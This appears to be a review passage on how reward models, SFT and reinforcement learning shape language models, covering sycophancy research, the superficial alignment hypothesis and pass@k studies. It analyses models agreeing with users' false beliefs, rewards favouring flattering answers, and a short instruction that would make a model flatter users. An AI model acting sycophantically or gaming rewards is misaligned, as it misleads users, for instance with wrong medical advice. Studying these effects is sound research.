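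Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement in practice, using questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar tests. In some prompts the user asks a question and guesses the wrong answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others the user asks whether the model is sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and the researchers scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

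On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when users challenged an earlier answer. Corrective answers scored higher on most prompts, so preference training should make a model more truthful on those prompts.

The researchers also checked whether these gaps predict behavior. They had a different model write $N$ answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-$N$. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had received a higher reward and less common on the rest. That model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before.

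One weakness is that the agreeing answers came from a model told to support the user, while the corrections came from one told to put accuracy first. The reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher more for their encouraging tone than for the agreement itself. A user would get the same wrong medical advice either way, but if tone is the cause, developers could address it by training the model to correct people more warmly.

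### Does firm knowledge protect a model?

Shapira and colleagues remark that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is "confident in its own knowledge independent of the user's stance". They attribute this to the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model agrees with the user. The factor is 0.21 if the model agrees 30% of the time but only about 0.01 if it agrees 1% of the time. A model that rarely agrees in this way would be like a well-trained doctor whom patients can't sway.

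A case with only two possible answers tests the remark. Let $\Delta$ be the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. The solution then becomes a rule about odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\exp(\beta\Delta)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p'$ is the chance of agreeing after training. This has the same form as the rule for how a vote filter changes an error's share of the pretraining text, with $\exp(\beta\Delta)$ in place of $k$. Here, though, the penalty limits how far training can move the odds. The table shows that limit for several strengths of $\beta\Delta$:

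| Chance of agreeing before training | $\beta\Delta=1$ | $\beta\Delta=3$ | $\beta\Delta=5$ | $\beta\Delta=10$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 69% |

Firm knowledge protects a model only while optimization pressure is modest. At a strength of 1, the remark is largely accurate. The unsure model now agrees more often than not, while the confident one still corrects the user 97% of the time. At a strength of 5, the confident model agrees with the false claim in 60% of its answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is still only about 0.01, but it now multiplies a difference of about 147 between $m_1$ and $m_0$.

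More initial confidence helps the model resist agreeing with a false answer, but the benefit grows slowly. Agreement reaches 50% when $\beta\Delta$ equals $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 4.6 for a 1% starting chance and 9.2 for a 0.01% chance, so making the false answer a hundred times rarer here only doubles the pressure needed. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning that aims at the reward itself can start out rarer and still come to dominate if the reinforcement learning is diverse enough.

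The same arithmetic can also make a model more truthful. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it half the time. If evaluators favor the correct answer with a strength of 5, the model's error rate falls from 50% to 0.7%.

Even slightly biased evaluators can create strong pressure. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, $\Delta$ is about 0.2, and a $\beta$ of 25 brings $\beta\Delta$ to 5. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty weight of 0.005, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 200 for rewards measured in standard deviations. Training stopped well short of the ideal solution. After 200 steps, formatting and length had responded to changes in the reward as if $\beta$ were between 41 and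 49. If agreement responded similarly, a reward gap of 0.11 standard deviations would be enough for a strength of 5. In the paper's reward model, a gap that size means evaluators would prefer one answer about 56% of the time. This is a rough extrapolation from one small model, but a strength of 5 does not look extreme.

The phrase "independent of the user's stance" also matters because $p$ is the chance of agreeing after the user has stated the false belief. A model might answer a neutral question about antibiotics correctly 99% of the time but still agree 30% of the time when a user confidently states a false belief about them, perhaps because people do the same in many forum threads in its pretraining text. That model would still start in the 30% row of the table, so testing a model on neutral questions is not enough to show that it is protected.

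### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, $\lambda$, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They looked for the smallest change to the trained model that would keep it from agreeing more often than the starting model, and proved that the right penalty for a prompt is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

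If correction already earns more reward than agreement, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. In the two-answer example, the penalty equals $\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is positive, so it cancels the advantage of agreeing. Training can still improve other qualities, such as clarity, by changing which agreeing answers and which corrections the model gives.

The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If the starting model agrees with false claims 30% of the time, the corrected model will too, so any sycophancy from the pretraining text or SFT remains. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single average penalty. They did not train a model with it, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman where a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

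The method also needs a program that can detect, during training, when the model agrees with a false claim. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model can endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention. A model trained with this program may learn forms of agreement that the program misses.

### How real training differs from the formula

The solution describes an ideal case in which training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all of them, so rewarding agreement about restaurants could make a model more agreeable about antibiotics, and an update that improves its tone could damage its French. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights. Unrewarded distinctions survive in the formula, but a real model could still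 lose some of them, and such losses may explain InstructGPT's lower test scores.

Even so, the covariance rule predicts real training fairly well. Wang and colleagues edited reward models to raise or lower the value of features such as headers and lists, and calculated the covariances before training. Across 54 training runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which their forecasts were consistent, and explained 82% of the response in formatting and length. They predicted quality less well. Their forecast of how far the reward would depart from the scores of stronger reward models ranked the edits well for the first 30 steps, but the covariances among a model's answers change as the model does, and by step 200 the order had reversed.

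They also found that the strength of the penalty did not affect how fast the model's formatting first responded to a changed reward. It affected only where the response leveled off, which was at about half the ideal amount. The pressure on a model's knowledge therefore depends on how long training runs as well as on $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that stopping early can itself act as a penalty.

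Rewarding a model for correctness can also increase its deference. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the Price equation, a rule from evolutionary biology, to each training update. When an update multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, the average of any fixed feature of the answers, such as deference, changes by the covariance between that feature and the factor. This holds exactly for any update, even with shared weights, but it can only account for changes after they happen.

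In one experiment, a small model was trained on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model finished training with almost no tendency to follow them. At 50%, it ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion in one run out of three, and at both 75% and 90%, it did so in two out of three. Before the model could do the arithmetic, following suggestions that were right half the time earned more reward than guessing among four options. The model could have learned the arithmetic, since one trained without suggestions reached 99% accuracy. So rewarding only correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model will be independent of its listener if the listener's suggestions are often right.

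SFT has no comparable penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. Korbak and colleagues describe it as fitting the model to the distribution of its training examples. If 30% of the example answers to users with false beliefs agree with them, the best fit is to agree 30% of the time, even if the base model agreed only 1% of the time. In practice, a short run of SFT leaves much of the base model's behavior in place. But preference training usually starts from the SFT model, and its penalty then keeps the model close to the SFT model rather than the base model. If SFT had raised the chance of agreeing from 1% to 30%, preference training at a strength of 1 would raise it to 54%, compared with 2.7% if it had started from the base model.

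## Fine-tuning experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers studying how much later training changes real models have mostly argued about the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining. If this is right, a base model trained on enough pharmacology has already learned what antibiotics do, and a little fine-tuning, or even a good prompt, should be enough to get a clear answer from it.

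### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2023 with a model called LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no preference training. They wrote 200 of the examples themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The other 750 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers chose these partly by votes. From each Stack Exchange community, they took high-scoring questions and the top answer to each, if it scored at least 10.

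Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or called it a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Training a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its answers. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding only 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

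These models are now far out of date, but the design of the test still matters. Counting ties as successes makes LIMA look better, since the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge significant contact between the groups that wrote the test and training prompts. The bigger problem is that neither the crowd workers, who judged which answer was better, nor ChatGPT, which judged how helpful an answer was, compared the answers with an answer key. A thousand examples were therefore enough to win a good deal of approval. The plateau was also in approval, so accuracy could have kept rising, or fallen, without showing up in the results.

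### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

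The base model's top choice matched the fine-tuned model's token at 77.7% of positions, and that token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Most of the lower-ranked tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

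This supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because the base model always continued from the tuned model's text rather than its own. If the mismatches were spread evenly and at random, a base model writing alone would depart from the tuned answer by about the fifth token.

A few tokens can also decide what an answer asserts. If a user writes that antibiotics will clear up a cold, a reply that opens with "You're right" and one that opens with "Actually" may differ in a single choice, after which the base model can easily predict the rest of either reply. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues list the beginnings of "Of course" and "Great question" among the tokens that tuning favored. The average difference can therefore be low even if tuning greatly changes how often a model agrees with its users, because the differences are concentrated where a reply responds to what the user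 has said.

### Prompting instead of training

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might have the same effect. The researchers' method, URIAL, doesn't change the model's weights. It adds about 1,000 tokens before the user's question, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges. The sample answers greet the user, go through the points in order and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality, and ChatGPT scored their safety.

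| Model | Factuality | Average of six scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B base, simple template | 3.14 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base with URIAL | 4.16 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.26 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B base with URIAL | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.29 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B base with URIAL | 4.65 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.54 | 4.67 |

For two of the three base models, a prompt did slightly better than the developers' tuning. Llama 2 7B's factuality score rose even though the sample exchanges in the prompt contained almost no facts that could help with other questions. Either the prompt brought out knowledge that the simple template had left unused, or GPT-4 scored the same knowledge higher because the answer was better organized. Human raters agreed with the GPT-based comparisons 87.8% of the time, but they also like well-organized answers, so their agreement doesn't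 rule out the second explanation.

In one comparison with URIAL, tuning also seems to have done damage. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the Mistral base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta, while Mistral 7B Instruct, the tuned version, answered that the name had not changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on one set of machine-written instructions cut its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. As with InstructGPT's lower test scores, tuning may have erased the knowledge or may only have kept it from showing up in the answers.

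Open models, with or without URIAL, were weak at mathematics and coding, and the researchers did not recommend dropping tuning for such tasks. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL fell short of fine-tuning on MT-Bench, an established test of instruction following, especially with more capable base models. Adding carefully chosen examples to the prompt narrowed the gap.

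### Scores that keep rising with more examples

LIMA and URIAL were both judged largely on chat. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with correct answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, following instructions, or questions that take several steps to answer. Scores rose with the number of examples, $D$, roughly as a power law:

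$$\text{score}\propto D^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $\gamma$ were 0.2, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6, so a model that scored 30% after 100 examples would score about 48% after 1,000. A power law can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but the models' scores had not leveled off early as LIMA's ratings had.

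To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling through the full training set.

They also fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The copy trained on math got 46.5% of the GSM8K test right, and the copy trained on LIMA got 14.7%. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers, using the instructions Zhou and colleagues gave their judges. It rated the LIMA copy's answer better on 84.4% of the problems and the math copy's better on 0.24%.

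These figures give a minimum for how often the judge chose a wrong answer over a right one. The math copy must have been right where the LIMA copy was wrong on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of the problems. Even if every tie, every unrecorded result and every win for the math copy fell among those problems, the judge still preferred the LIMA copy's wrong answer on at least 16% of the whole test. These math problems are easy to check, but the judge apparently responded to the chatbot style. If developers had used the same judge for preference training, they would have rewarded the less accurate model.

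The judge, GPT-4o, sometimes preferred the more accurate copy. On questions that took several steps to answer, the copy trained for the task was more accurate, by 36% to 21%, and GPT-4o preferred it by 57% to 20%. A judge can favor the more accurate answers or the less accurate ones, depending on how the right and wrong answers are written.

### Teaching news after pretraining

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn new facts after pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and one that needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy they had fine-tuned to reason in steps, on data that included no news from after the cutoff.

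| Share of questions answered correctly | Base: direct | Base: two-step | Reasoning copy: direct | Reasoning copy: two-step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before learning the news | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning on the news | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| With the news in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The direct scores after fine-tuning partly reflect memorization, because the models had trained on those exact questions. The two-step questions are a better test, and scores on them also rose. So a model can learn facts after pretraining, and the hypothesis is false if "almost entirely" means that it can't. This is unsurprising, because fine-tuning on example answers uses nearly the same loss calculation as pretraining and so can teach facts in much the same way.

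The top row is evidence for elicitation. Reasoning practice alone raised the direct score from 8% to 32%, although none of the practice material contained the news. The extra correct answers must have come from what the model had already learned or from better guesses.

Newly taught facts can also be unreliable. The models often made up details of the events they had just studied, though the reasoning copy did so less. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) says the dominant view is that SFT mainly elicits abilities from pretraining, and cites studies in which forcing new knowledge into models at this stage led them to make more things up. Similarly, a doctor who memorizes a drug company's leaflet the night before clinic may still be unreliable on anything it leaves out.

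### Changing only the output layer

How much of the benefit of tuning could come from restyling alone? Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure this by restricting where a model could change. The layers of a language model turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. The output layer then multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, $W$, to give every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues left every other layer of the base model alone and added an adjustment, $\Delta W$, to the output layer:

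$$\text{scores}=(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

Chen and colleagues trained the adjustment to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of Llama 2 Chat as closely as possible. The adjustment could change which words the model was likely to produce, but not how the model processed the text. They call what such an adjustment can capture "superficial knowledge".

| Test and model size | Base | New output layer | Chat model |
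|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Across the two sizes, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on mathematics, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, and all of the gain on tests of toxic and harmful answers.

In one math problem, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model ignored the quantities, added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it wrote out the three multiplications correctly but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model reached the correct total, $694. The change of style got the model to work in steps and use multiplication it could already do, but did not make it add the results correctly.

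Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper changes, such as better reasoning and use of context. But the remaining gap doesn't show that the chat model gained new knowledge. The base model may have had the ability in its earlier layers, in a form that a new output layer couldn't use. On TruthfulQA, an answer had to be both true and informative to count, so vague or rambling answers may explain part of the base models' low scores.

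### Lambert's middle position

Lambert's elicitation theory keeps the intuition behind LIMA but rejects its conclusion about small amounts of data. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article on Interconnects, Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. Teams start each season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more from these improvements than from a new chassis. Similarly, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by improving the training that followed most of its pretraining.

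On this view, a few thousand examples can greatly change how a model chats, but bringing out harder skills takes many more. Lambert gives about a million prompts as a rough industry norm for excellent instruction tuning. LIMA wrongly inferred that a small set of examples must be enough to bring out abilities the model already has. Similarly, a doctor who knows pharmacology may still need years of practice to explain it well.

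Lambert sees reinforcement learning as the best evidence for the theory. Training on a few thousand math problems with automatically checked answers can improve a model more than training on millions of worked examples. Lambert thinks this is because the training reinforces behavior already latent in the pretraining data. Whether it can also create new abilities depends partly on how often a base model finds the answer when given many attempts, which reinforcement learning researchers have measured.

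The theory is hard to refute as it stands. Lambert acknowledges that it is difficult to tell when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model saw it in pretraining. Under that assumption, almost any improvement counts as elicitation. Lambert also counts mid-training as a method of elicitation, although it can involve billions of tokens of new material.

### Measuring a task by its shortest program

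Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to replace this dispute over words with a quantity. They define a task, $T$, by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school math, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the output "five" would score 1. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches the target:

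$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\geq\delta\}$$

For math at 90% accuracy, this is presumably a very long program, because it has to understand English as well as calculate. Now suppose the program can use a model's weights, $\theta$, without their counting toward its length:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\geq\delta\}$$

The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

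$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

The definitions adapt Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, to tasks with many inputs and imperfect scores. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is small.

No procedure can calculate these lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work. The length of any such program is an upper bound on the true minimum. They built programs in three ways, based on the kinds of evidence others had offered for the hypothesis. Some programs contain a prompt, as in URIAL. Some contain a few training examples and fine-tune the model on them, as in LIMA. Others contain a small set of additional weights.

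The model itself compresses the prompts and examples. Text that the model assigns a probability of $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, which is the pretraining loss in different units. A sentence with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. The better the model predicts an example, the less that example adds to a program's length.

### Half a kilobyte of instructions

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to three pretrained models: SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3. With no adaptation, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or 90 words of plain text) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Much of that program may have been code, since the script for a prompting method takes 3,704 bits before any examples. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap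 with human translations. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey rules such as avoiding commas, the models needed programs of a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores.

By comparison, Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage used about 24 terabytes of text. A few hundred bytes are too few to teach arithmetic or French, so most of what the models needed for these scores must have come from the weights.

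Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a few examples did best in the middle range, and additional weights did best among the longest. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested a much smaller set of additional weights. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, that adjust the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%, whereas SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that in SFT the model has to learn every detail of a worked example, relevant or not, while a reward for correctness isolates what matters.

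That result needs some caution because the starting model had already been post-trained, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The paper also lists a second score for the starting model, 88.2%, from an earlier study. Measured against that score, the gain would be much smaller.

### Post-training makes the programs shorter

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, the model was already close to its best, so programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. In their terms, pretraining makes strong performance possible, and post-training makes it accessible with much less information. Similarly, an experienced doctor may need only a patient's notes where a newly qualified one would need a long briefing.

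Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The pretrained model may already have had abilities that the researchers' programs failed to elicit, or post-training may have added new ones. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations, because the upper bounds can be far too high.

These upper bounds on program length can be loose. The pretrained version of SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store a new copy of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. A program of about that length could contain the post-trained model and score 82.8% without the pretrained one. Loose bounds don't undermine the main result for Olmo 3 32B, since a shorter program would only strengthen it. But they make the drop in length after post-training harder to interpret,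 because someone might still find a much shorter program for the pretrained models.

The post-training data for both model families also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained models may have needed so little help because they had practiced for these tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the comparison with translation and a test of logical relations between sentences. Mid-training may also have contributed. In most of the experiments, the pretrained checkpoint came from the end of the first training stage, before SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens of selected text. If that was also true of this comparison, some of the drop came from pretraining in the broad sense.

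### Do the earlier objections survive?

Raghavendra and colleagues objected mainly that performance keeps improving with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score, so a task can need little information to reach a good score and far more to reach an excellent one. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and even their longest programs didn't substantially improve on that. On this reading, both sides are right about the data, because a few examples bring out a lot of ability and many more bring out or add the rest.

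They also reject Chen and colleagues' test of what is superficial. Fine-tuning only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. They see no reason to call an ability superficial only if changing the last layer can bring it out, since a prompt can be very short and still change what happens in every layer.

These replies work partly because the restated hypothesis makes a weaker claim. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. They also didn't measure how long a program would have to be without a model, so the claim that these tasks are complex rests on a reasonable assumption. They count software libraries as part of the computer, which keeps the programs short. Their approach makes it possible to compare results that earlier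 researchers had reported in terms of examples, weights or prompts, but readers still have to decide how much information counts as a little.

### A short program can also flatter

For the comparison with an expert's education, the program's effect on the model's behavior matters more than its length. The instruction "agree with whatever the user believes about medicine" is about ten tokens long. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can be specified in at most 17 bits, so the whole instruction fits into about 170 bits. A capable model could follow it without losing any knowledge of antibiotics. Flattery may be as superficial as honesty when measured by task complexity, even though a flattering model would give users very different advice from an honest one.

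A thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains at most one bit, so a few hundred approval clicks could in principle supply as much information as Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers. A small set of examples can also improve some answers and make others worse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) expanded a model's fine-tuning data with 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages were reversed.

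An early forum dispute over LIMA made the limits of the hypothesis fairly clear. The post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* argued that simple fine-tuning or prompting can't guarantee that a model won't give false or deceptive answers. A reply pointed out that the hypothesis doesn't claim they can.

Most of these experiments used demonstrations, in a prompt or in fine-tuning, to bring out an ability, then measured the model's performance. The chat models in the URIAL and output-layer comparisons had been through preference training, but those studies did not vary what the evaluators rewarded. Llama 2 Chat's higher TruthfulQA scores show that a model can become more truthful during post-training that includes training for evaluators' approval. They don't show what approval contributed, or how the model would respond to a user who had already stated the wrong answer.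 To test that, researchers would need to train copies of one model for evaluators with different tastes, check that the copies retain the same medical knowledge, and then have a user insist to each that antibiotics cure colds.

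## Reinforcement learning experiments: old abilities or new ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can more than double a base model's score on a mathematics test without showing it any worked solutions. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only makes the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, or also teaches it to solve problems it could not solve at all. If it teaches new abilities, that counts against the strict superficial alignment hypothesis, because those abilities came from after pretraining.

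### One success in many attempts

To look for ability that an ordinary test would miss, researchers let a model try each problem many times. The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that reaches the right diagnosis once in 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.5%, so it would seem unable to do the task on an ordinary test. Its pass@256 is 72%, and its pass@1,024 is over 99%.

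Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts would include at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one attempt in ten is right, half of all sets of five include it, so pass@5 is 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%, while a trained copy solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. The copy's average pass@1 is 45%, compared with 6% for the base model. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the copy solves only the first.

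The number of attempts has to be realistic. With unlimited attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, and a model with many tries at a question with a short numerical answer may get it right by guessing.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each base model without SFT first, using GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

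The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition for strong high school students at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

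Longer training made the model more reliable but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
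| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve, and the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They also found that the base model gave high probability to solutions the trained model had written, but they checked only two problems.

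Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, though known for discovery, makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach and doesn't extend that reach. Distillation did extend it, even though the method is known for imitation. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

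The falling pass@256 also bears on the retention claim, that later training leaves earlier knowledge in place. Under the ideal reweighting formula, rewarding only correct answers could never make a correct answer less likely on any problem. Real training did make some less likely, presumably because the model uses the same weights for every problem. These runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but adding a weak one lowered pass@128 further. So even training with an answer key narrowed the range of problems the model solved. The lost solutions may have disappeared or only become too rare to appear in the samples.

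### Learning to combine known skills

Much pretraining text resembles the mathematics in these tests, so it is hard to tell what a base model could already do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of characters. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct what each function does, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another.

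After practicing on combinations of two functions, the model got better at longer ones that it had never practiced. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 30% on combinations of three functions and reached 15% on combinations of four. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this improvement. The skill also transferred to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate components.

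In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up only on tasks where they already do fairly well. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 workshop paper, supports this claim with a small model whose entire pretraining data was known. The model first learned to apply single rewriting rules to symbols, then received a reward only for correct final answers. After this training, it solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

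Longer training on more varied tasks may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They found that the trained model could solve some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, they saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. Their starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can add to a distilled model rather than to a base model.

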